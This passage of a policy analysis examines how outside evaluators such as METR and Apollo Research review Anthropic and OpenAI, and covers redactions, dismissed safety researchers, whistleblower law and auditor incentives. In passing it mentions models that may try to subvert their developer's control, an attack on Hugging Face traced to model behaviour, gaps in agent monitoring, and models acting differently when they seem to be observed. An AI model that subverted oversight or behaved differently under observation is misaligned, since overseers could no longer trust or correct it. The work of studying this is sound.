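METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's original report.

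Anthropic received METR's list of objections on 25 March and a draft of the review on 14 April. METR then prepared two versions of the review. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other allowed for a correction METR expected from Anthropic, which would say that one survey respondent had not answered the key question. The second version dropped the objection that the summary was misleading but still judged the survey to be weak evidence. The review therefore seems to have led directly to a more accurate account of the survey, but the February report's case still rested on that survey.

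METR also recommended that Anthropic survey more people, in neutral terms, and let them give any percentage as an answer. It recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration too, such as improvements in algorithms or changes in research spending. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident in its assessment than before. Partial acceleration, which METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking, had become a central question. But Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of model improvements in February, so it may have come to focus on partial acceleration even without METR's criticism.

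### Evaluators move in

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would let evaluators work in its offices, with desks, access badges and a view of its training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings, including what access the company had refused them, without Anthropic's editorial control. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, explains that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction, which led to loud calls for the American government to act.

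Musk and Altman expressed support within hours. Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, soon followed with posts. Ough warns that AI companies have not always followed through on such initiatives. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. But he suggests that companies might keep this promise because it could help them avoid legislation.

Evaluators had been asking for this kind of access. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company rather than the model. For example, a company's monitoring may not cover everything its models do.

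On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, the consultancy whose staff had advised the Indian weaving plants, as its first partner under the pledge. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

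On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also said in the announcement that it was working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

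OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a research group that develops ways to study AI systems, on 16 November. Apollo's team is to spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR plans two assessments, the first of which looks for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz. The second assessment would test the company's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI have agreed on it only provisionally.

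Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR unusual access for a report it published in May 2026 on the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside AI companies. They let METR test internal models and review confidential evidence. METR gave each company a private report, and each then decided which confidential evidence METR could publish, but none had editorial control. Microsoft and xAI are not on METR's list of companies it has worked with on risk assessments, though they could choose other evaluators. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent outside checks, but Microsoft did not.

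### How the terms compare

The table compares the two arrangements with the clearest terms. Anthropic's column combines the access it announced in October with the terms of an assessment that METR began in August and published in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six with employee-like access; the equivalent of about two and a half full-time on the November assessment | Six |
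| Duration | Eleven weeks for the November assessment | Four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the question |
| Choice of questions | The speed of AI research; Anthropic dropped one planned check midway | Four questions that closely match those Apollo published six weeks earlier |
| Redaction right | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
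| Freedom to report disagreement | METR can publish its main conclusions and say whether redactions affect them | Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how redactions limit them |

In their open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum and more than 100 signatories set out five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. Evaluators should be independent, developers should use several of them, and their methods and findings should be public. Developers should not be able to punish evaluators for unwelcome conclusions, and should give them the same access as senior staff who do similar work. Some signatories work for evaluators and could benefit if developers accepted these terms, but others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, are academics.

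Anthropic nearly meets the letter's condition on access and comes closer to it than OpenAI does. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team can.

OpenAI gives each evaluator the access it considers necessary for a particular assessment, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. The company describes the agreements as a first phase and says they fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks it is plausible that they do, because the accord's demands are loose. But he argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's separate pledge in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

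The critics are right about the pledge, since employees have access to more than selected records. The restriction matters because an evaluator may not think to ask for the most important evidence, as with the owner's video of acid deposits at Davis-Besse. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, so it could miss a problem that arose in another.

OpenAI has some reason for caution, because an evaluator can be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. A narrower assessment can also be more useful in one respect, because everyone knows in advance which claims it is meant to test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four such claims on 1 October, including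 that a model has never tried to subvert its developer during internal use. OpenAI adopted almost the same list, which suggests that Apollo had a good deal of influence over what it would investigate.

A more worrying restriction in Apollo's agreement is that it cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week. If the records were incomplete and OpenAI refused to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that the company had declined to confirm something, and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing rumours, but it could also block the kind of evidence that taught David Beim much of what he learned about the New York Fed, which was employees' descriptions of how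 the place really worked.

Both developers largely meet the letter's condition of using several evaluators, though under the letter, companies should also encourage evaluators to explain their disagreements with each other. The independence of Accenture and Goodfire is harder to judge than METR's, because both companies sell commercial services. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment.

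During the May review, Anthropic could veto publication, although it neither did so nor redacted anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that by October the company could no longer block METR's conclusions. The letter also calls for evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board. It would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security.

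Protection from retaliation is probably the hardest condition for a voluntary arrangement to meet, because a company can retaliate against an evaluator by not inviting it back. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The signatories want AI companies to standardise terms like these, and they cite AEF-1 as an example. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. Their adoption is useful, but evaluators cannot make a developer accept the standard's terms. AEF-1 may also be too weak on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman has criticised it for overlooking pending job offers, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's assessment team, who declined. METR had the person's work reviewed by a colleague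 without that conflict.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR published its most ambitious assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. It wanted to know how much faster the company was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. The team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the company announced employee-like access. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

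METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was highly uncertain and that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

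However, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, the other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The tests are also becoming less informative because the best models now do so well on them.

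METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the overall rate has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

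Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported the doubling on the day METR published its estimate. An outside estimate can reach people who would never read a company's risk report, but a short news summary gives them a single number without the wide range around it.

METR could publish this much because Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, some intermediate measurements, forecasts and details of what was slowing research down. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

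That is a reasonable worry. Estimates of algorithmic progress could show competitors which kinds of research are productive, and a faster race could make AI more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Later in November OpenAI published data on how well its own models had predicted text over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. So at least one developer thought it could safely release a detailed measure of its progress.

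Readers can check parts of METR's assessment. The published ranges show how much the estimate depends on the method, and independent test results show whether Anthropic's released models have improved unusually quickly. Readers can also judge whether METR's published reasoning makes sense. But they can't retrace how METR weighed the confidential evidence, including any evidence behind its guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

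METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. This makes the evidence's absence matter more, because a second evaluator with the same access might have produced quite a different estimate. Letting a second evaluator see the confidential material would test METR's judgement without giving the material to competitors.

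In October, Anthropic said its evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. Three weeks later, the public got the conclusions but little of the evidence. Anthropic complied with the wording of Amodei's pledge, which covered findings, practices and access but did not promise that evaluators could publish everything behind their findings.

Anthropic also narrowed the assessment midway by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. The result would have been useful because it is easier for a company to say that safety is a priority than to devote expensive computing power to it. METR could at least tell the public that the check had not taken place.

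The project was small. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks would put in about 1,100 hours, fewer than nuclear inspectors spent at the Davis-Besse plant in 1999, when it was getting unusually little attention. METR was studying one question rather than inspecting a whole site, but it also lacked the inspectors' decades of experience of what to look for.

### What the public report left out

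METR's access to confidential documents produced a more easily checked finding about Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was only just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but could plausibly exceed two.

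METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, but readers would probably have reacted differently if they had known how close the estimate was to two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the threshold. An outsider who had seen only the public report could have suspected this but would have had little evidence.

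This case illustrates how an embedded evaluator can be useful even when it cannot publish most of what it sees. It can compare a company's public statements with its private ones and tell readers when the two give different impressions. It needs the company's permission to describe the difference, and Anthropic gave it here.

### What companies have done differently

The clearest change is in how Anthropic treats evaluators. In the spring, METR reviewed documents under an agreement that let the company veto publication. By the autumn, METR had people in Anthropic's offices and could publish its conclusions without the company's approval. METR had said in the May review that it wanted to end such vetoes, but the attack on Hugging Face and the public alarm in September probably put far more pressure on companies than METR's preference did.

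METR staff tested the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and found gaps at both companies. Both have reportedly fixed some of the gaps, though METR had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

Major decisions that an evaluator changed are harder to find. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in the same month that METR published its estimate, but Amodei had already called on the industry to slow down in September, naming the acceleration of AI research as his main concern. METR's estimate may have strengthened the case for a pause inside the company, but there is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI's evaluators had only just started work in late November, so their findings could hardly have affected its decisions yet.

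The evaluators have not yet had to tell a developer that a model it wants to release is too dangerous, which would be the most difficult test. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May but agreed that the risk was very low, and in November it again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. A company can accept criticism of its reasoning fairly easily if the evaluator supports its decision.

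Nearly all of these outsiders judge the companies' work rather than help with it. Goodfire is the main exception, because OpenAI's researchers will use its analysis to improve training. METR sometimes gives practical advice, as it did on Anthropic's survey. In 2025 it recommended changes to OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models and published an account of the company's response.

Such advice is like that given to the Indian weaving plants where the consultants did not stay, and those plants changed much less than the others. If Anthropic wants a better way to measure how much AI is speeding up its research, its own staff will have to find time to build one, and a growing number of evaluators are waiting to assess it.

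## How does the structure of AI companies change which mechanism works?

Frontier developers are few enough that outsiders could afford to place staff inside all of them. These companies already employ many of the people who might advise them, so outsiders are probably more useful to the leading ones as evaluators than as advisers. But evaluators depend on executives for access and on employees for candid answers. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

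### A few companies full of experts

Twelve companies had safety plans in early 2026. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI, and a team of that size at each of the twelve would require 72 people. If each person cost $400,000 a year, that would be about $29 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on such work, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle, though finding 72 qualified people might be.

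The small number of developers probably makes certification less valuable. A certificate helps customers choose among hundreds of unfamiliar suppliers, but a bank or ministry choosing among five well-known AI companies can question each one directly. A standard for frontier developers would therefore need backing from a law or from several large customers acting together.

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed are an example of how much outside expertise ends up inside AI companies. According to their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, Jasmine Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Before joining OpenAI, they started a cross-industry paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. A public guide to testing models would teach such people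 little, though it could help a company that employs nobody like them.

In-house experts may be misinformed about their own company's conduct. Stein-Perlman argues in *Safety consultations for AI lab employees* that AI companies have an incentive to mislead their staff as well as the public, and that employees make worse decisions as a result. He offered employees of five developers confidential calls to explain what their companies were doing about safety. He gives no figures on how often employees are misinformed. If he is right, an evaluator's report could be useful to the staff of the company it describes.

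### Speed, competition and secrecy

AI companies replace their models so quickly that outside reviews can be out of date when they appear. METR's review of Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 came out in May 2026, but Anthropic's staff had been using a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, since February. An evaluator inside the company could have started on the newer model right away. Tests that an adviser builds into the company's software can also help, because they run automatically on every new model. Frequent releases do the most harm to standards that prescribe particular tests.

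Competition weakens guidance and advisers, because neither removes the disadvantage of waiting while a rival releases its model. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports the views of Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September and had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He is only one former employee, but Anthropic also cited competition when it withdrew its commitment to pause.

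A binding standard could reduce this problem by making every competitor wait. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect would depend partly on whether federal officials used their new power.

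Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to spread good practices from one AI company to another. A nuclear engineer who visits another company's plant can copy a good procedure at his own, but an evaluator who sees a clever monitoring system at Anthropic probably cannot describe it to OpenAI. Published guidance may be most useful here, if embedded staff can write up general lessons from several companies without revealing where they learned them.

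The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets some limits on secrecy. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents the law makes it publish, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A state investigator could check whether a redaction was justified. The rule does not cover redactions from an independent evaluator's report, such as those Anthropic made to METR's assessment in November.

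### Who can delay a release

Safety staff at AI companies mostly advise on releases, while senior executives decide. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's plan, the chief executive and a designated officer made release decisions. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI has three bodies responsible for overseeing safety: the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. In September 2024 OpenAI said that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, but does not require it to give safety staff a veto.

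When a few executives hold the authority, a company can change direction quickly. After Amodei promised to admit evaluators, Altman matched the promise the same day, which is faster than any standards committee works. But executives can reverse such a promise just as quickly, so it will probably last longer if a law or contract supports it.

OpenAI's history suggests that safety staff often lose arguments. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by that August. Mira Murati, a senior executive who had also just left, often had to settle disputes between safety researchers and the commercial team. Three board members focused on safety lost their seats after the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine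 that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI felt a "chilling effect". *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the head of the team that prepared for catastrophic risks gave up the job to become an intern on a healthcare project, and announced the move only weeks later.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

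Employees seem to have had more influence when they protested in public. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Coxon's posts about his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Amodei and Altman made their promises about evaluators within the week. But the public record is biased, because a company has little reason to announce that an engineer's objection delayed a launch.

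An outside standard could give safety staff more influence even without strict enforcement, because an engineer who can point to a written rule is in a better position than one who has to ask a product manager for a favour. This is an inference from how such companies are organised, and no study appears to have tested it.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

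Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI while METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, examined the company's records of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

The three published their letter a week after the news broke and gave further details on social media. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said OpenAI had told him in person but not in writing that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and says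 he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove it afterwards, but it did not. She said she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

OpenAI disputes that it punished anyone for speaking about safety. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that some of the alleged mishandling involved the evaluator, although OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not fire employees for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed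 with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies. Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on. Both could be partly right, because a general ban on sharing secrets may be clear without it being clear how the ban applies to an official contact for evaluators. OpenAI has not published the messages or documents, so outsiders cannot judge whether it had good grounds. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also fired two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024, one of them from a safety team.

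The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR in November, but it granted narrower access than Altman had promised. There is no evidence that it did so because of the dismissals.

An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, but not what he did wrong, has good reason to say less, whether or not the company was right. Casual remarks would probably stop first. On-site advisers may have less trouble getting staff to speak candidly, because they usually report only to the company, so staff have less reason to worry about where a remark will end up.

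Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. One possible rule would let employees answer any question in an arranged interview and make the evaluator responsible for keeping the answers confidential. Limits on what the evaluator can publish would protect the company's secrets without putting the employee's job at risk.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

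SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who told only METR about a serious danger would probably have weaker protection than one who told the attorney general.

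The danger must also meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

No such threshold applies when an employee reports that the company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by misleading the public about whether it followed its safety plan. LawAI argues that all employees have this protection, whether or not they work on safety. But a vague safety plan makes few specific commitments that an employee could report the company for breaking, so it also weakens the protection of the people best placed to notice a problem.

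California's AI safety law does not protect whistleblowers who are contractors or who work for outside evaluators, although AI companies often use contractors to test their models. Early drafts covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, at most 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue.

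A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief must also consider whether the case will frighten other employees into silence. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the person who made the report every month and inform directors every quarter.

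Federal law adds little protection for employees who report dangers. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no law had been broken. A version proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill would also protect contractors. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

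Confidentiality agreements can silence former employees too. In 2024, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but an employee who wants to speak to a journalist or an evaluator still depends on the company's goodwill or public attention.

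### Access or evaluators: which was scarcer?

In 2024 a METR employee argued that AI companies' unwillingness to share access and information held back outside evaluation more than METR's lack of capacity did. The employee acknowledged that METR could not promise thorough evaluations to every leading company at short notice, but said that some useful work required few people, such as commenting on a draft safety plan or having one METR employee observe a company's processes. METR had an interest in this argument, since it put most of the responsibility on the companies.

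Events in 2026 largely support the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI opened up to outside scrutiny within about two months of Coxon's resignation, too short a time for evaluators to have trained many new people. The change was in how much the companies' leaders wanted this scrutiny, or felt they had to accept it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations called the new commitments a step forward but said they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

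Evaluators' capacity has become a more serious limit since then. METR's team for its November assessment of Anthropic was small, and METR has since taken on OpenAI too. METR and Redwood Research described their investigation of the Hugging Face attack as "brief". If Google, Meta and xAI admitted evaluators on similar terms next year, the shortage of qualified people could easily become the main problem. Access would still matter, because even a large team can achieve little if the company withholds relevant records or its employees are afraid to talk.

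### Three kinds of developer

The best mechanism probably differs between developers. The table compares three kinds of developer, based partly on Stelling and colleagues' 2025 grading of safety plans. The last two columns are inferences from evidence on other industries and from each company's public record.

| Kind of developer | Examples and record | Strongest reason for not adopting a practice | Mechanism most likely to help |
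|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with a large safety staff | Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best-scoring plans | Does not want the cost of delay | Embedded evaluator, backed by a standard that binds rivals |
| Leader with a small safety staff | Possibly xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card | Lacks people, at least at first | On-site adviser, then a binding standard if the company refuses help |
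| Maker of open-weight models | DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published plan to score | Does not know how to make safeguards last | Shared research and published tests, with an adviser before release |

Anthropic and OpenAI employ many people who know how to test a model. The companies are more likely to skip or shorten a test because of a launch date than because they don't understand it. They may also struggle to prove they have been careful, which an independent evaluator can help with. Advisers could still be useful for specialised work, such as Goodfire's analysis of OpenAI's models.

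xAI's place in the table is a guess based on its record, not on a count of its staff. A leading developer that can afford enormous data centres can also afford a safety team, so a shortage of safety staff is partly a choice. If such a company turned down a free adviser, the case for a legal duty would be stronger.

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Users can then remove its safeguards, and the company cannot monitor what they do with it. Outsiders can study such a model without the company's permission, so embedded evaluators are less necessary after release. They could still be valuable before release, because the company cannot recall the model afterward.

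DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, probably felt less pressure to publish a plan. But pressure alone would not solve the technical problem, which is that users who have a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards. Until researchers find safeguards that are harder to remove, the only dependable way for such a company to contain a dangerous ability is to keep the weights private or make sure the model never acquires the ability.

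## How does the market for safety advice and auditing change the answer?

If a company chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient, and an experiment in India suggests that the effect can be large. Advice suffers much less from this problem, because a company that pays for help usually wants it to work. METR is funded by donations rather than direct payment from the companies it evaluates, but critics say that its staff and funders are too close to those companies.

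### Who sells, and who pays them

The market has only about a dozen buyers and few qualified sellers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the model. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands.

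| Kind of seller | Example | Who pays | Main reason to be lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | METR | Donors | May lose access to the company |
| Research start-up | Goodfire | Investors and customers | May want a contract, or a buyer for the whole business |
| Consultancy | Accenture, Booz Allen | Clients | May have other business with the company |
| Accountancy or certification firm | Schellman, which assesses companies' security and AI controls | Usually the company it assesses | The company can hire someone else next time |
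| Government institute | Britain's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | May need the company's voluntary cooperation |

Buyers and the public struggle to judge how good these organisations' work is. A reassuring report may mean that the model is safe or that the tests were weak, and catastrophes are so rare that a poor evaluator could work for years without anyone noticing. Krywko points out that no standard defines a rigorous audit. The tester's identity can also affect the result. Transluce found in August that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee, though such effects were small on average.

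METR lists foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. In an older post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Even with these restrictions, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

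METR accepts free use of developers' models. Gyges argues that METR is therefore not financially independent, because this access is worth millions of dollars. But any evaluator needs access to the models it tests, and METR can't pay salaries with it. METR also uses the access for its general research and engineering, though, so it would need a replacement if a developer withdrew it.

Some of the donors' money also comes from people with a stake in AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.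 The next wave of that money depends on two AI companies going public. Evaluators who expect their field's funding to rise with the value of AI companies have some interest in the industry's success, though a donor this far removed probably has little influence over any single report.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves much more money, since each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also earns money from helping clients use Anthropic's models. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. It is hard to see how Accenture could meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

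Goodfire has a different conflict of interest, because a start-up that might one day sell itself to a company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic backs. Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, which makes it less likely to flatter OpenAI in the hope of a sale. Still, the conflict remains, and a sale would turn Goodfire's independent staff into OpenAI employees.

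### Why a checker chosen by the firm has reason to be lenient

Payment can influence an evaluator's findings even if the fee doesn't depend on them, because the company can choose a different evaluator next year.

Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $5 million a year and hopes to keep it for four more years. If a harsh report makes losing the contract 25 percentage points more likely, the report costs the evaluator $5 million on average. A lenient report could lead to a scandal that costs the evaluator $50 million in lost work from other clients, but if there is only a 2% chance that anyone discovers the leniency, the average cost is $1 million. The evaluator therefore makes more money by being lenient. If someone regularly rechecked its work and the chance of discovery rose to 20%, leniency would cost $10 million on average, and the evaluator would make more money by being honest.

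These figures are invented, and many evaluators care about more than money. But the example suggests that evaluators would profit more from honesty if the company didn't choose them, or if leniency were easier to detect.

The small number of developers buying evaluations makes the pressure worse, because an evaluator that loses one client could lose a large share of the available work. The shortage of evaluators partly offsets this. A developer that dropped METR after a critical report would attract attention, and few other evaluators could give its safety claims as much credibility.

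### The experiment on auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required a yearly environmental audit of plants with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visited the plant three times, measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor from those the regulator had approved, and paid the fee.

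Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, while the others continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
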